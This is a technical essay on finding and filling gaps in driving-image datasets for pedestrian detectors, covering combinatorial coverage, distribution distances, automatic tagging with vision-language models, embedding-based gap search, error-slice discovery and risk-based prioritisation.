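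A low coverage score can come from combinations that someone should have removed as impossible or meaningless. Three of the Cityscapes labels never change in the training set: the recording car itself, the region outside the evaluated area, and licence plates. A label that never changes leaves at least half of its combinations empty. The number of pairs implies that these three labels account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing combinations, and that the training score would be about 98% without them. The validation set also contains no tunnels, which is a real gap.

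None of the 34 classes describes light or weather. Cityscapes has only daytime images but still scores 89.8%, because those images contain most of the possible combinations of classes such as cars, riders and traffic signs. Adding time of day as a 35th attribute, with the values day and night, would create 136 more combinations, of which the training set contains 65. That would lower the score only to about 87.4%, even though the dataset has no night images. A team that looked only at the percentage could easily miss this gap, so the list of missing combinations is more useful.

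### Minimum numbers and weights

T-wise coverage counts a combination as covered once a single image contains it, so the 12 rainy-night images in the table above get the same credit as 12,000 would. One fix is to require a minimum count, n, and give partial credit below it. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) calculates coverage as min(n, c)/n, where c is how often a type of scene occurs. With n = 300, the 12 rainy-night images would score 4%.

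Braat and colleagues study trajectory planning, in which software chooses the car's path, rather than vision. They sort recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore by nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or following another vehicle, and by the combinations in which these occur. They assume that complicated scenes take more practice, so they estimate the planner's competence in a scene by multiplying coverage by one minus a complexity score. They report that this estimate correlates with a trained planner's performance. However, their recordings contain a snapshot every half second, so a car that waits 30 seconds at a crossing adds 60 to the count. For images too, n should refer to separate occasions, and its size has to come from experiments with the detector.

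A single minimum treats a clear day in the city and a foggy night in the country as equally important. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let engineers give each value a weight. The required number of images for a combination is normally the product of its weights, and projection coverage is

Σ min(images present, images required) / Σ images required,

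where both sums run over all valid combinations of k values.

In the example with time, weather and road, suppose that night and fog each have a weight of 20 and all other values a weight of 10. Clear weather in the city then requires 100 images, night in the city 200, and night with fog 400. The requirements for all 21 pairs add up to 3,200, though one image can count toward three pairs. If fog occurs only by day and the dataset meets every other requirement, 600 of the 3,200 are missing and coverage is 81%, compared with 90% when every pair counts equally. Extra daytime images cannot make up for this because images above a pair's required number don't count.

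Each weight applies to a single value, so the weights don't account for conditions that are dangerous only in combination. A low sun may be harmless over a dry road, and a wet road harmless under cloud, while the two together produce a glare that blinds the camera. Multiplying two ordinary weights gives this pair an ordinary requirement, so a team would have to set the requirement for such combinations by hand.

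Cheng and colleagues show why nobody tries to cover every combination of conditions. With 20 attributes of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs of values and 30,780 triples (the paper prints 10,260, a third of the correct number). Choosing images well is hard even when there are few combinations to cover. They prove that finding the one image that adds most to three-way coverage belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in all cases, and they use a general optimisation program to find it.

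Their demonstration describes the view from a car by six attributes: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, and the presence of a car ahead and of an oncoming car. Starting from five existing images, their tool proposed six more, which they produced with a driving simulator and a generative network. Together, the 11 images contained every possible pair of attribute values. The tool correctly left out driving in the second lane of a single-lane road. Lighting was not one of the attributes, so all 11 images could have shown daytime.

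### Finding the most general gap

A dataset without any night images would lack 6 of the 18 full combinations in the example and 5 of the 21 pairs, and a tool that listed all 11 would make it hard to see that they are all missing for the same reason. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) solves this by searching for patterns in which some attributes can take any value. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of items match it. The search returns only the maximal uncovered patterns, those that would become covered if any one of their fixed values were left open. For the dataset without night, it returns a single pattern, "night, any weather, any road". For the dataset with fog only by day, it returns "dusk, fog, any road" and "night, fog, any road".

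Asudeh and colleagues tested the search on tables, not images. One table recorded the sex, age group, race and marital status of 6,889 people in the American criminal justice system. Each value of each attribute occurred at least ten times, so counting one attribute at a time would have found no gaps. The search found 65 uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs of values. One pair was widowed Hispanic people, of whom the data contained two.

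They also tested whether such gaps affect predictions. They trained a classifier to predict who had reoffended, and it was 76% accurate on a random test set. When they removed all Hispanic women from the training data, its accuracy on 20 Hispanic women held back for testing fell below 50%. Accuracy for this group rose as they returned 20, 40, 60 and then 80 Hispanic women to the training data, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. A test on 20 people is too small to establish the exact shape of the curve. The figure of 40 also comes from a small model with four input attributes, and a vision network, which learns from pixels, may need far more examples.

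The method keeps the number of new items small by choosing ones that fill several gaps at once. If a dataset lacks night with fog, night with country roads, and fog with country roads, one image of a foggy night in the country fills all three. Finding the smallest set that fills every gap is again too slow in general, so Asudeh and colleagues repeatedly choose the combination that fills the most remaining gaps. For the criminal records, an expert first ruled out combinations that were meaningless or unrealistic, such as unknown marital status. Five kinds of person were then enough to cover all remaining pairs.

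Covering every pair with as few items as possible causes problems when the items are training images. If all the foggy nights in a dataset come from country roads, pairwise coverage can be complete even though the team doesn't know how the detector behaves on a foggy night in town. If the detector fails on those images, the team also can't tell whether the fog or the unlit road caused the failure. A team with enough resources should therefore spread the new images over several values of the other attributes.

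Filling every gap is rarely practical. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a required minimum of 50 listings per pattern, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Most specified values for five or six attributes, fewer than 40 specified two, and only one specified a single value. Asudeh and colleagues suggest starting with the most general patterns because these leave the largest gaps. For a safety-critical system, this order should be adjusted for risk, because a narrow pattern such as a child on an unlit crossing in rain may matter more than a broad but harmless one.

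### Comparing the proportions with operation

Minimum numbers do not show whether the proportions in a dataset match those met in operation, which matters above all for a representative test set. A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance,

D = ½ × Σ |q(c) − p(c)|,

where q(c) is the share of condition c in the dataset and p(c) its share in operation. It ranges from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, and it equals the share of images that would have to move to another condition to make the proportions match.

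Suppose 20% of driving in operation is at night and 10% is in rain, independently of each other. For the dataset with 12 rainy nights, each of the four cells in the table is then off by 1.88 percentage points, and D is 0.038. Less than 4% of the images would have to move to another cell to match operation, although 94% of the expected rainy nights are missing. A rare condition has little influence on a distance that adds up differences in shares, just as it has little influence on an average loss.

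Aviation has gone furthest in turning such measures into a procedure, because EASA expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center first choose a source for the expected proportions. They prefer recorded operational data, then a representative simulation, then a physically motivated assumption, then expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, they mark the parameter as undefined. They document the choice in every case.

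EASA's guidance names the chi-squared test among the methods for the comparison itself. The test asks whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and with large datasets the answer is nearly always yes. If 20% of operation is at night and 20.5% of a dataset's images are, the chi-squared value is 1.6 for 10,000 images, well below the usual limit of 3.84. For a million images with the same proportions it is 156, and the test rejects a dataset whose mismatch is trivial. Stefani and colleagues therefore turn to measures of the size of the difference. One is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of the number of images from chi-squared and gives about 0.01 in both cases. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

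D_KL = Σ p(c) × log(p(c)/q(c)),

which is 0 for identical proportions and grows quickly when the dataset has far too little of something that is common in operation. They suggest reading values below 0.05 as excellent, values from 0.15 as a reason for targeted sampling, and values from 0.5 as a failure. They stress that these limits are engineering guidance and that no regulator has set them.

With natural logarithms, the divergence for the rainy-night dataset is 0.041, which would count as excellent. The dataset would score even better under the procedure of Stefani and colleagues, which compares one parameter at a time, because the shares of night and of rain both match exactly. The procedure checks combinations only at the next stage, pairwise coverage, where 12 images are enough to count the pair as present, so a dataset with almost no rainy nights could pass both stages. Stefani and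 colleagues designed the procedure for aircraft encounters and leave joint proportions out of its scope, but anyone who adopts it for images should add a minimum number of images for each pair.

If a condition is empty, q(c) is zero and the divergence becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to replace the zero with a tiny share, for which Stefani and colleagues use one in a million. If the invented dataset had no rainy nights, this would give a divergence of about 0.18, which would be a reason for more sampling. A share of one in a thousand would give about 0.04, which would count as excellent even though rainy nights were missing. Stefani and colleagues fix a single value for all parameters and document it, which makes results comparable, but listing the empty conditions avoids the problem.

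### When nobody knows the operating proportions

All these distances need the shares in operation, which a developer can only estimate, particularly before the system is in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, include this uncertainty in the result. They begin with a prior guess y for the share of each condition, taken from traffic surveys, weather archives or experts, and a strength n₀ that expresses how many observations the guess is worth. After n observed situations, of which k show the condition, the estimated share is

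(n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n).

Nobody can justify one exact value of n₀, so the developer calculates the distance between the test set and operation at both ends of a range, such as 5 to 20. The two results form an interval, and a wide interval is a sign that the developer needs more observations from operation.

Suppose that experts expect 2% of trips to take place on rainy nights, and that a log of 100 separate trips contains five such trips. The estimated share is 4.9% if the experts' guess is given the weight of 5 observations and 4.5% if it is given the weight of 20. In either case, a test set with 2% rainy nights has less than half the estimated share. With thousands of trips in the log, the guess would hardly affect the estimate. The interval from 4.5% to 4.9% is misleadingly narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about how much to trust the experts. Five rainy nights in 100 trips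 are consistent with a true share from about 2% to 10%. The full method can also represent this sampling uncertainty, but the paper's numerical example uses only average estimates.

That example has five attributes with two values each, and hence 32 conditions. Its 1,600 test scenarios deliberately contain extra bad weather, town roads, night, heavy traffic and low speeds, yet their calculated distance from operation is only 0.001 to 0.005. This distance grows with n₀ exactly as it would if the test scenarios had also served as the observations from operation, which suggests that the test set was largely compared with itself. Undoing this effect gives a distance of about 0.37 from the prior guess. The example therefore illustrates how the calculation works, but it provides no evidence that a test set with so many extra difficult scenes is representative.

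Dependencies between attributes need as much care as the shares. Multiplying the share of night by the share of heavy traffic overstates how often they coincide if roads empty after dark. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues explicitly model a few dependencies, making weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depend on time of day. When the dependencies are unknown, they recommend recalculating the result under different assumptions to see how much it changes.

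### Attributes that nobody counted

Every measure described so far depends on the list of attributes, and Cody and colleagues show that such measures can fail badly when the list omits a relevant attribute. They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% at 90 degrees. They described each image by the digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, and how much ink it has. Rotation changes none of these much, and coverage calculated from them did not correlate with the errors.

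They then added a fourth attribute, the region of an embedding where the image falls, using a second network trained on upright digits. Coverage now helped identify difficult images. At 45 degrees, the classifier recognised 18% of the images that contained a pair of values absent from training, and 49% of the rest. At 15 degrees, the figures were 81% and 96%.

Even so, the obvious measure of a coverage gap did not predict overall accuracy. The share of pairs in the rotated images that were absent from training stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell sharply. The share of training pairs absent from the rotated images did rise steadily, from 4% to 28%. At 90 degrees, the network recognised only 21% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training. Handwritten digits are very different from street scenes, but such a weak result on an easy task is a reason not to assume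 that a combination is safe because the training data covers it.

Adding a forgotten attribute later can require few or no new tests if the attribute already varied in the old ones. Gladisch and colleagues started with a model of roads and lanes whose 15 attributes required 420 tests to cover all pairs of values, then added road friction with four levels. When all the old tests had normal friction, the new attribute required 63 more tests. When friction had varied at random in the old tests, nine of ten trials required no new tests and the other required one. Similarly, adding pedestrians' clothing as an attribute would require few or no new images in a dataset recorded on many ordinary nights, provided that someone tags the clothing in the old images.

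## Finding gaps without a list or labels

Counting the images that show each condition requires a tag on every image, and most recordings have none. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 2,800 hours to tag a million images for a single attribute. Developers therefore take tags from other records or have a network assign them. Tags reveal only the gaps that someone has thought to name. To find others, engineers examine how images spread across an embedding and look for patterns in the detector's errors.

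### Tags from clocks, maps and exposure settings

The easiest tags to produce come from the recording log, whose times and positions can be used to calculate the height of the sun. Clock time alone is less reliable. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) used clock time to sort wildlife-camera photographs into day (10:00 to 18:00) and night (23:00 to 04:00) in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, a paper from the software company Kitware. They acknowledge some noise in the result. The cameras are in the American Southwest, where the sun sets before 17:00 in December, so some of the "day" photographs were probably dark. Leaving out the hours between the two ranges also removes most photographs taken at dusk.

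If the position of each image is known, a map can help identify what the data lacks. Kroth and colleagues used the GPS tracks of two driving datasets to query OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. Nobody had labelled roundabouts in either dataset, but the queries found only four in nuScenes and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded from a truck in Bavaria. The method works less well for temporary features such as roadworks, and the map may have changed since the recording.

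Kroth and colleagues consider the Open-Meteo archive as a source of past weather data. Its values come from meteorological models that describe areas several kilometres across, so a heavy shower in one district can appear as drizzle over the whole city or not appear at all. The archive can help find drives that may contain rain, but someone still has to check the images.

An image with low average brightness probably shows night, but cameras compensate for darkness with longer exposures and more amplification, so a night image can be as bright as a daytime one. If the log includes exposure time and amplification, dividing the pixel values by both gives a better estimate of the light in the scene. A tunnel at noon will still be tagged as dark, which is wrong as a time of day but may be more useful for a detector than the correct time.

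### Comparing an image with a sentence

Tagging rain, fog and wet roads requires a model that recognises what the image shows. A conventional classifier needs labelled examples for every new tag, whereas a vision-language model needs only a description. CLIP, the best-known such model, learned from a huge collection of captioned images to place each image close to its own caption in a shared embedding space.

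To tag an image, a developer writes a sentence for each value, such as "a street by day" and "a street at night". The model turns the image into a list of numbers v and each sentence into a list t. Their cosine similarity is

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (|v| × |t|),

where v · t is the sum of the products of matching entries and the bars stand for length. It is 1 when both lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The image receives the tag of the sentence with the higher similarity, and the margin between the two similarities serves as a measure of confidence. If the night sentence scores 0.27 and the day sentence 0.22, the margin is 0.05. With scores of 0.241 and 0.239 it is only 0.002, and a person should check the image.

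On BDD100K, the driving dataset with many night images, Hashemi and colleagues reached a precision and recall of 98% for night with this method, but only 78% and 72% for rain. Precision is the share of images given a tag for which the tag is correct, and recall is the share of images that should have a tag and were given it. Most of the rain errors had small margins, so checking the images with small margins by hand would remove many of these errors. The method is weaker for gradual conditions. Hashemi and colleagues used only pairs of opposites because adding values such as dusk lowered the accuracy, so every dusk image has to be tagged as day or night.

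Larger vision-language models can give written answers to questions about an image. Rivera, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models*, tested several of them at the Technical University of Munich on 257 hand-labelled scenes from German roads. They report accuracy and macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one tag, and macro F1 averages it over all tags, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one. The table shows the model with the best macro F1 for each attribute.

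| Attribute | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road condition | 99.2% | 86.6% |
| Glare that impairs vision | 88.7% | 81.6% |
| Time of day | 90.7% | 54.1% |
| Weather | 76.7% | 37.5% |

For time of day, the tags were daytime, night, twilight and undefined. A model with F1 scores of 95%, 90%, 30% and 0% on these four would average about 54%. It could tag nine images in ten correctly and still be nearly useless for counting twilight images. Rivera and colleagues caution that some of the difficult tags had fewer than ten examples, which makes their scores unstable. However, the rare tags are the ones that matter for finding gaps.

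Some of the errors come from different definitions of the same word. In one scene with snow on the ground and raindrops on the lens, most models chose "snowy" while the annotators chose "rainy". BDD100K labels a scene as snowy when snow lies on the ground, whereas the Munich team uses the word only for falling snow. A team should therefore include the definitions from its own checklist in the question it asks the model.

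Rivera and colleagues also compared the vision-language models with ResNets, standard image classifiers trained on BDD100K's own labels, for weather and type of surroundings. The ResNets had higher accuracy for both attributes, by 2 and 16 percentage points, but the best vision-language models had higher macro F1 for both, by about 6 and 34 points. Two columns of the published table are probably swapped, because it lists one model with an accuracy of 36.5% and a macro F1 of 77.8% for the same attribute, which is hardly possible. It is therefore unclear which difference belongs to which attribute.

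Rain is difficult for other models too. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model recognised clear weather in over 90% of cases and snow every time, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear ones when the signs of rain were faint. Fine-tuning can help, but it requires the kind of labels that developers hoped to do without. *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an F1 score of up to 91.1% after fine-tuning CLIP on a dataset with about 80 hours of annotated driving video.

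### The cost of tagging, and SCOUT

The models in the Munich study took between 0.4 and 15 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. Asking one question about each of a million images would take about five days with the fastest model and nearly six months with the slowest.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) made this faster by training a small network, SCOUT, to imitate a large one. They used 90,000 short driving scenes from the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on labels for part of a set of 10,000 scenes, then used it to label the remaining 80,000. SCOUT learned to reproduce these labels from embeddings that the car's perception software already computes, so it doesn't have to process the images again. It needed 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. At that rate, 100,000 scenes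 would take about eight days, instead of 80 with the large model. Macro F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, but it would have been 0.70 with 10,000 training scenes instead of 80,000.

These figures deserve some caution. The paper treats its labels as human, but a largely automatic annotator produced them, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels would be. Yildiz and colleagues also report that the large model got every label right in 76.2% of scenes but only 84.5% of individual labels right. These two figures are hard to reconcile because, with 68 labels per scene, an average of about 44 would have to be wrong in the other scenes.

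SCOUT's labels describe traffic conflicts, such as a car turning across another's path, but not light or weather. The same approach could work for these conditions if the car's embeddings contain the necessary information. However, a perception network that has learned to recognise a car equally well in rain and sunshine may have discarded the signs of rain.

### How tagging errors distort a rare count

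Even a small error rate can make a tagger's count of a rare condition badly wrong. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 day images and 100 night images, and a tagger finds 95% of the night images but wrongly tags 1% of the day images as night. It tags 95 + 100 = 195 images as night, nearly twice the true number. If the dataset had no night images, the tagger would still tag 100 images as night, and a team that looked only at the count would miss the gap.

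If the error rates are known, a developer can correct the count:

estimated night images = (tagged − f × N) / (r − f),

where N is the number of all images, f the false-positive rate and r the recall. Here this gives (195 − 101) / 0.94 = 100, as it should. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the true rate could be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%, the estimate ranges from 153 down to 47. Measuring f to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 hand-checked day images, whereas looking through the 195 tagged images takes half an hour and removes the false ones directly.

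Missed night images are harder to find than false positives, because there are 5 of them among some 9,900 other images. They are also less dangerous, since they make the gap look larger than it is and lead at worst to unnecessary recording, while false positives hide a gap.

Wrong tags also distort the performance measured on a slice. Of the 195 images tagged as night, 95 show night and 100 show day. If each image contains one pedestrian, and the detector misses 40% of pedestrians at night and 5% by day, its measured miss rate for night is (95 × 40% + 100 × 5%) / 195, or 22%, about half the true rate.

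*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of noisy tags on 200,000 simulated samples. Each sample had nine yes-or-no attributes, four of which applied to only about 5% of samples. With good tags, all versions of the search found nearly the same weak slices as a search with perfect tags. With very noisy tags, the simplest version found only the few slices with very high error rates, while a version that compensated for the noise found significantly more.

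Existing labels also contain errors. The tagger used by Hashemi and colleagues marked some images as night in a part of BDD100K that was supposedly all daytime, and most of these images did show night. Images where the tagger and the existing label disagree are therefore a good place to start checking.

### Looking for sparse regions in an embedding

A tagger can count only conditions that someone has described. An embedding places images with unusual content away from the rest even when no one has a word for that content, so engineers can search the embedding for regions with few images.

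One measure is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Hashemi and colleagues use k = 20. In the invented dataset with only 12 rainy nights, each of these images has at most 11 neighbours of its own kind. The search for 20 neighbours has to extend as far as dry nights or rainy days, so the distance is large.

The measure can reveal a shortage that the total number of images doesn't show. In a BDD100K sample with 100 night images, the radius for night was 0.334. When Hashemi and colleagues added 1,000 daytime images, the radius didn't change, because the new images were elsewhere in the embedding. But near-duplicates can make the measure miss a shortage. Thirty successive frames of one rainy night lie so close together that the radius becomes tiny, even though they show only one situation. Developers should therefore keep only one frame per situation before measuring.

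If a condition is completely missing, the dataset has no images of it to measure from, so the developer needs unlabelled images from operation and measures the distance from each one to its neighbours in the dataset. A reasonable threshold is the distance that only 1% of the dataset's own images exceed. If a fleet sends back 100,000 images, about 1,000 will exceed the threshold even when nothing is missing, and a much larger number suggests a gap. Someone then has to look at the flagged images, because a corrupted file or an image taken through a dirty lens can also be far from everything in the dataset.

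Another measure divides the embedding into cells and calculates the share that contain at least one image. It measures how widely a dataset spreads, unlike neighbour distance, which shows how dense the data is in one place. In the BDD100K sample, adding the 1,000 daytime images raised the share of occupied cells from 9% to more than 55%, even though it did not improve coverage of night. A high share therefore doesn't show that any particular condition is present.

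The number of cells also depends on the developer's choices. An embedding of 512 numbers, each split into two intervals, has 2⁵¹² cells, far more than any dataset could fill. The developer therefore has to compress the embedding first. Three numbers with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells, but images that differed in the discarded numbers may share a cell. Filling 100% of the cells is not a sensible target either, because many cells correspond to no image that a camera could record.

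### Comparing two whole sets of images

Drift measures compare the distributions of two sets of embeddings, for example one from a dataset and one from recordings made in operation. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy. Its square is the average similarity between images within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set and 0.5 between them, the squared discrepancy is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. It is zero if the sets have the same distribution.

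The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarises each set by the mean μ of its embeddings and their covariance Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. It then calculates

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the embedding consisted of a single number, this would reduce to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², with σ as the standard deviation.

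Suppose day images lie around 0 and night images around 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. If 20% of operation is at night and the dataset has only day images, the means of the dataset and operation differ by 1.2 and their standard deviations by 1.6, so the distance is 1.2² + 1.6² = 4.0. If the missing condition is just as different from day but makes up only 0.1% of operation, the distance is about 0.0004, which is too small to distinguish from random variation between samples. Distances between whole sets can therefore reveal that a common condition is missing, but to find rare ones a developer has to examine individual images.

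FID also needs many images. Its network, Inception v3, produces 2,048 numbers per image, so the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 100 night images. Hashemi and colleagues use FID values only to compare subsets of the same data. This is safer than interpreting a single value, but differences in subset size can still bias the comparison.

### The choice of network

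All these measures depend on what the network has learned to distinguish. Hashemi and colleagues compared real day and night images from the wildlife cameras and from BDD100K. FID, which uses the same network for both datasets, was 300 for the wildlife cameras and 173 for BDD100K. A larger difference for the wildlife cameras is plausible, since they switch from colour to grey infrared at night. Drift gave the opposite order, 0.29 for the wildlife cameras and 0.51 for BDD100K, but it used a different network for each dataset, so the two values have no common scale. The wildlife network may also have learned to ignore part of the difference between day and night, because it was trained on images from both to recognise whether an animal was present.

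A general-purpose network failed altogether with rain and snow. It had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object, and it placed clear, rainy and snowy street scenes too close together because they contained the same objects. Hashemi and colleagues had to switch to a network trained to recognise weather. That works only for someone who already knows that weather matters. Nobody can choose a specialised network for a condition that hasn't been named, and the general one may miss it.

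Whole-image embeddings can also miss details of small objects. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high covers about 0.1% of a BDD100K image, so the embedding will hardly capture clothing. Reflective strips, which caused two of the three braking systems in Kidd and Spivey's tests to fail, would probably not stand out. Embedding a crop around each pedestrian makes such details visible, but each crop requires a bounding box. In unlabelled recordings the boxes come from the detector, so pedestrians it missed are not cropped.

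### From clustered errors to a tested description

Slice discovery starts from the detector's mistakes. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of images whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount and which are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search needs labelled images that the detector did not train on, because a network fits its training images too well to make many informative mistakes on them.

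The procedure runs the detector on these images and groups the ones with errors by their embeddings. A person or a model then describes what the images in a group have in common, for example "stop signs in snow". Finally, someone collects new images that match the description and measures the error rate on them.

The last step is essential because some groups will have high error rates by chance. If a detector fails on 10% of images and a program randomly divides 1,000 images into 100 groups of ten, on average about one group will have an error rate of 40% or more. An algorithm that searches for groups with many errors is even more likely to find groups like this.

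The early methods differed mainly in how they formed the groups. Spotlight (2022) searches the embedding for the sphere with the highest average loss that still contains a minimum share of the data. Domino (2022) fits a mixture of clusters to the CLIP embeddings, the correct labels and the predictions together, and then selects a description from a prepared set of phrases. Chen, Zhao and Xu explain in *HiBug2* (2025) that newer methods often reverse this order. These methods use a model to tag all images with many attributes, and then search for combinations of tags with a high error rate.

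Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such groups lead people to the right conclusions. They showed 15 participants 40 groups of images, found by Domino and a similar method called PlaneSpot, on which an object detector had performed badly. For comparison, participants also saw random samples of the detector's errors. The participants wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the detector was weak. For each description, the researchers gathered up to 40 new matching images and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its overall accuracy on that object.

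Descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot were correct more often than those based on random errors. But whether a description was correct was not significantly associated with how many of the group's images it fitted. For example, if 18 of 20 missed stop signs are in snow, the detector may still have found 500 other stop signs in snow that the group doesn't show. Different participants also often described the same group differently, so one person's description is a hypothesis to test. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents an interactive tool for this task, notes that when models summarise a slice automatically, their descriptions are often too general to capture the particular error.

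### How often discovered slices are real

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a paper from Apple, start with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model lists plausible difficulties for the task, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also captions a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then judges how well each object fits each hypothesis. Its score is

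c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the values it assigns to the answers "yes" and "no" before choosing one. The method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as c rises. This helps to filter out accidental groups and objects that the model has misjudged.

To test the method, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection error in over 12,000 images of streets, faces and everyday scenes. Annotators spent 1,500 hours on a benchmark that matches objects to these errors and to 21 kinds of segmentation error. On average, 7.3 of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for each known slice belonged to it. The average was 6.3 for HiBug2 and 2.8 for an older clustering method that Zhang and colleagues adapted to the task.

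| | GH-ESD | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slices reported | 102 | 3,666 |
| Share of reported slices that match a known one | 74% | 36% |
| Share of known slices found | 90% | 71% |

About 27 of GH-ESD's 102 slices and 2,300 of HiBug2's 3,666 therefore matched no known weakness. A team could check all of GH-ESD's slices by hand, but hardly all of HiBug2's. The success rate in practice is probably lower, partly because the language model that judged the matches also wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues also replaced all detector errors outside the defined slices with correct answers, so the benchmark lacks the miscellaneous errors that would mislead a search on real data.

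The breakdown by type of hypothesis matters most for unforeseen conditions. When the method used only the difficulties that the language model listed from general knowledge, an average of 6.2 of the top ten objects were correct. When it used only the hypotheses drawn from the images, the average was 2.1. Most of the success thus came from, in effect, a long, automatically written checklist. The image-based hypotheses, which are better suited to finding conditions nobody had anticipated, performed much worse on their own, although they did improve the combined result.

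There is some evidence that the slices are useful. Zhang and colleagues gave more weight in training to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The mean average precision for bicycles was 0.336, compared with 0.286 after ordinary fine-tuning on all bicycle images. However, they don't report applying the same weighting to a random set of images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right slice.

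Slice discovery cannot find a condition that is missing from the test images because, as *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out, it is limited to the evaluation dataset it receives. If a detector fails at night, a test set without night images will not show it. When the test set has only a few images of a condition, the result is inconclusive. For example, GH-ESD rejected "cars occluded severely by trees" because too few cars fitted the description. Someone repairing the detector would treat this as a failed hypothesis, but the shortage of such cars is also a possible gap in the dataset.

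### What a list can do that an embedding cannot

A listed attribute is easy to audit. If a requirement asks for 300 pedestrians at twilight, an inspector can count them in the images, which gives the kind of verifiable evidence that Abbaspour and colleagues want for dataset requirements. An inspector could also check that "the twentieth neighbour lies within 0.3" in a network's embedding, but nobody can say what that distance means for a pedestrian, and it changes whenever the team retrains the network. In the Kitware experiments, the radius for night images was about ten times larger in one network's embedding than in another's.

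Embeddings and slice discovery can point to something the list omits. For example, if missed pedestrians with reflective strips form a group, a person can recognise the pattern, test it on new images and add clothing to the checklist. The team can then count clothing like any other attribute.

The failures in a confirmed slice may come from a gap in the training data, the camera or wrong labels. The distance from the failures to the nearest training images helps to tell these causes apart. If the failures lie far from anything in the training set, more images of that kind are likely to help. If they have many close neighbours with correct labels, the detector has already been trained on plenty of similar scenes, and the team should examine the camera and the training method before recording more.

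## Choosing which gaps to fill and filling them with real images

A team usually finds more gaps than it can afford to fill with newly recorded and labelled images. Some gaps barely affect the detector, so the team should rank its gaps and set a target for each before it sends out a car to record new images.

### Ranking gaps by risk

The safety definition of risk, frequency times severity, suggests a simple score for a condition c:

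priority(c) = p(c) × (m(c) − m₀) × s(c).

Here p(c) is the share of pedestrians the system meets in condition c, m(c) is its miss rate there, m₀ is its miss rate in clear daylight, and s(c) is the severity of a miss relative to one on an ordinary street. The table uses invented values and an m₀ of 5%.

| Condition | Share of pedestrians | Miss rate | Relative severity | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
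| Night, unlit road | 3% | 40% | 3 | 31.5 |
| Night, lit street | 20% | 15% | 1 | 20 |
| Rain by day | 8% | 8% | 1 | 2.4 |
| Dense fog | 0.2% | 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Tunnel | 1% | 6% | 1 | 0.1 |

Unlit roads rank first, although the system meets nearly seven times as many pedestrians on lit streets at night. Fog has the highest miss rate but ranks low because it is so rare. Pedestrians in fog still face that miss rate, so a team should also set a maximum miss rate for every condition and exclude from the operating domain any condition that exceeds it.

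Crash statistics are a rough check on the first and last factors. According to *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (2024), from the University of Galway and the car supplier Valeo, nearly 49% of fatal collisions happen at night but only 25% of travel does. Fatal collisions are therefore about 2.9 times as frequent per unit of travel at night as by day. Alcohol and tiredness contribute to that figure, so it overstates the effect of darkness.

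A high score also doesn't mean that new images will help, since the cause may be the camera or the training method.

### Gaps that need only test images

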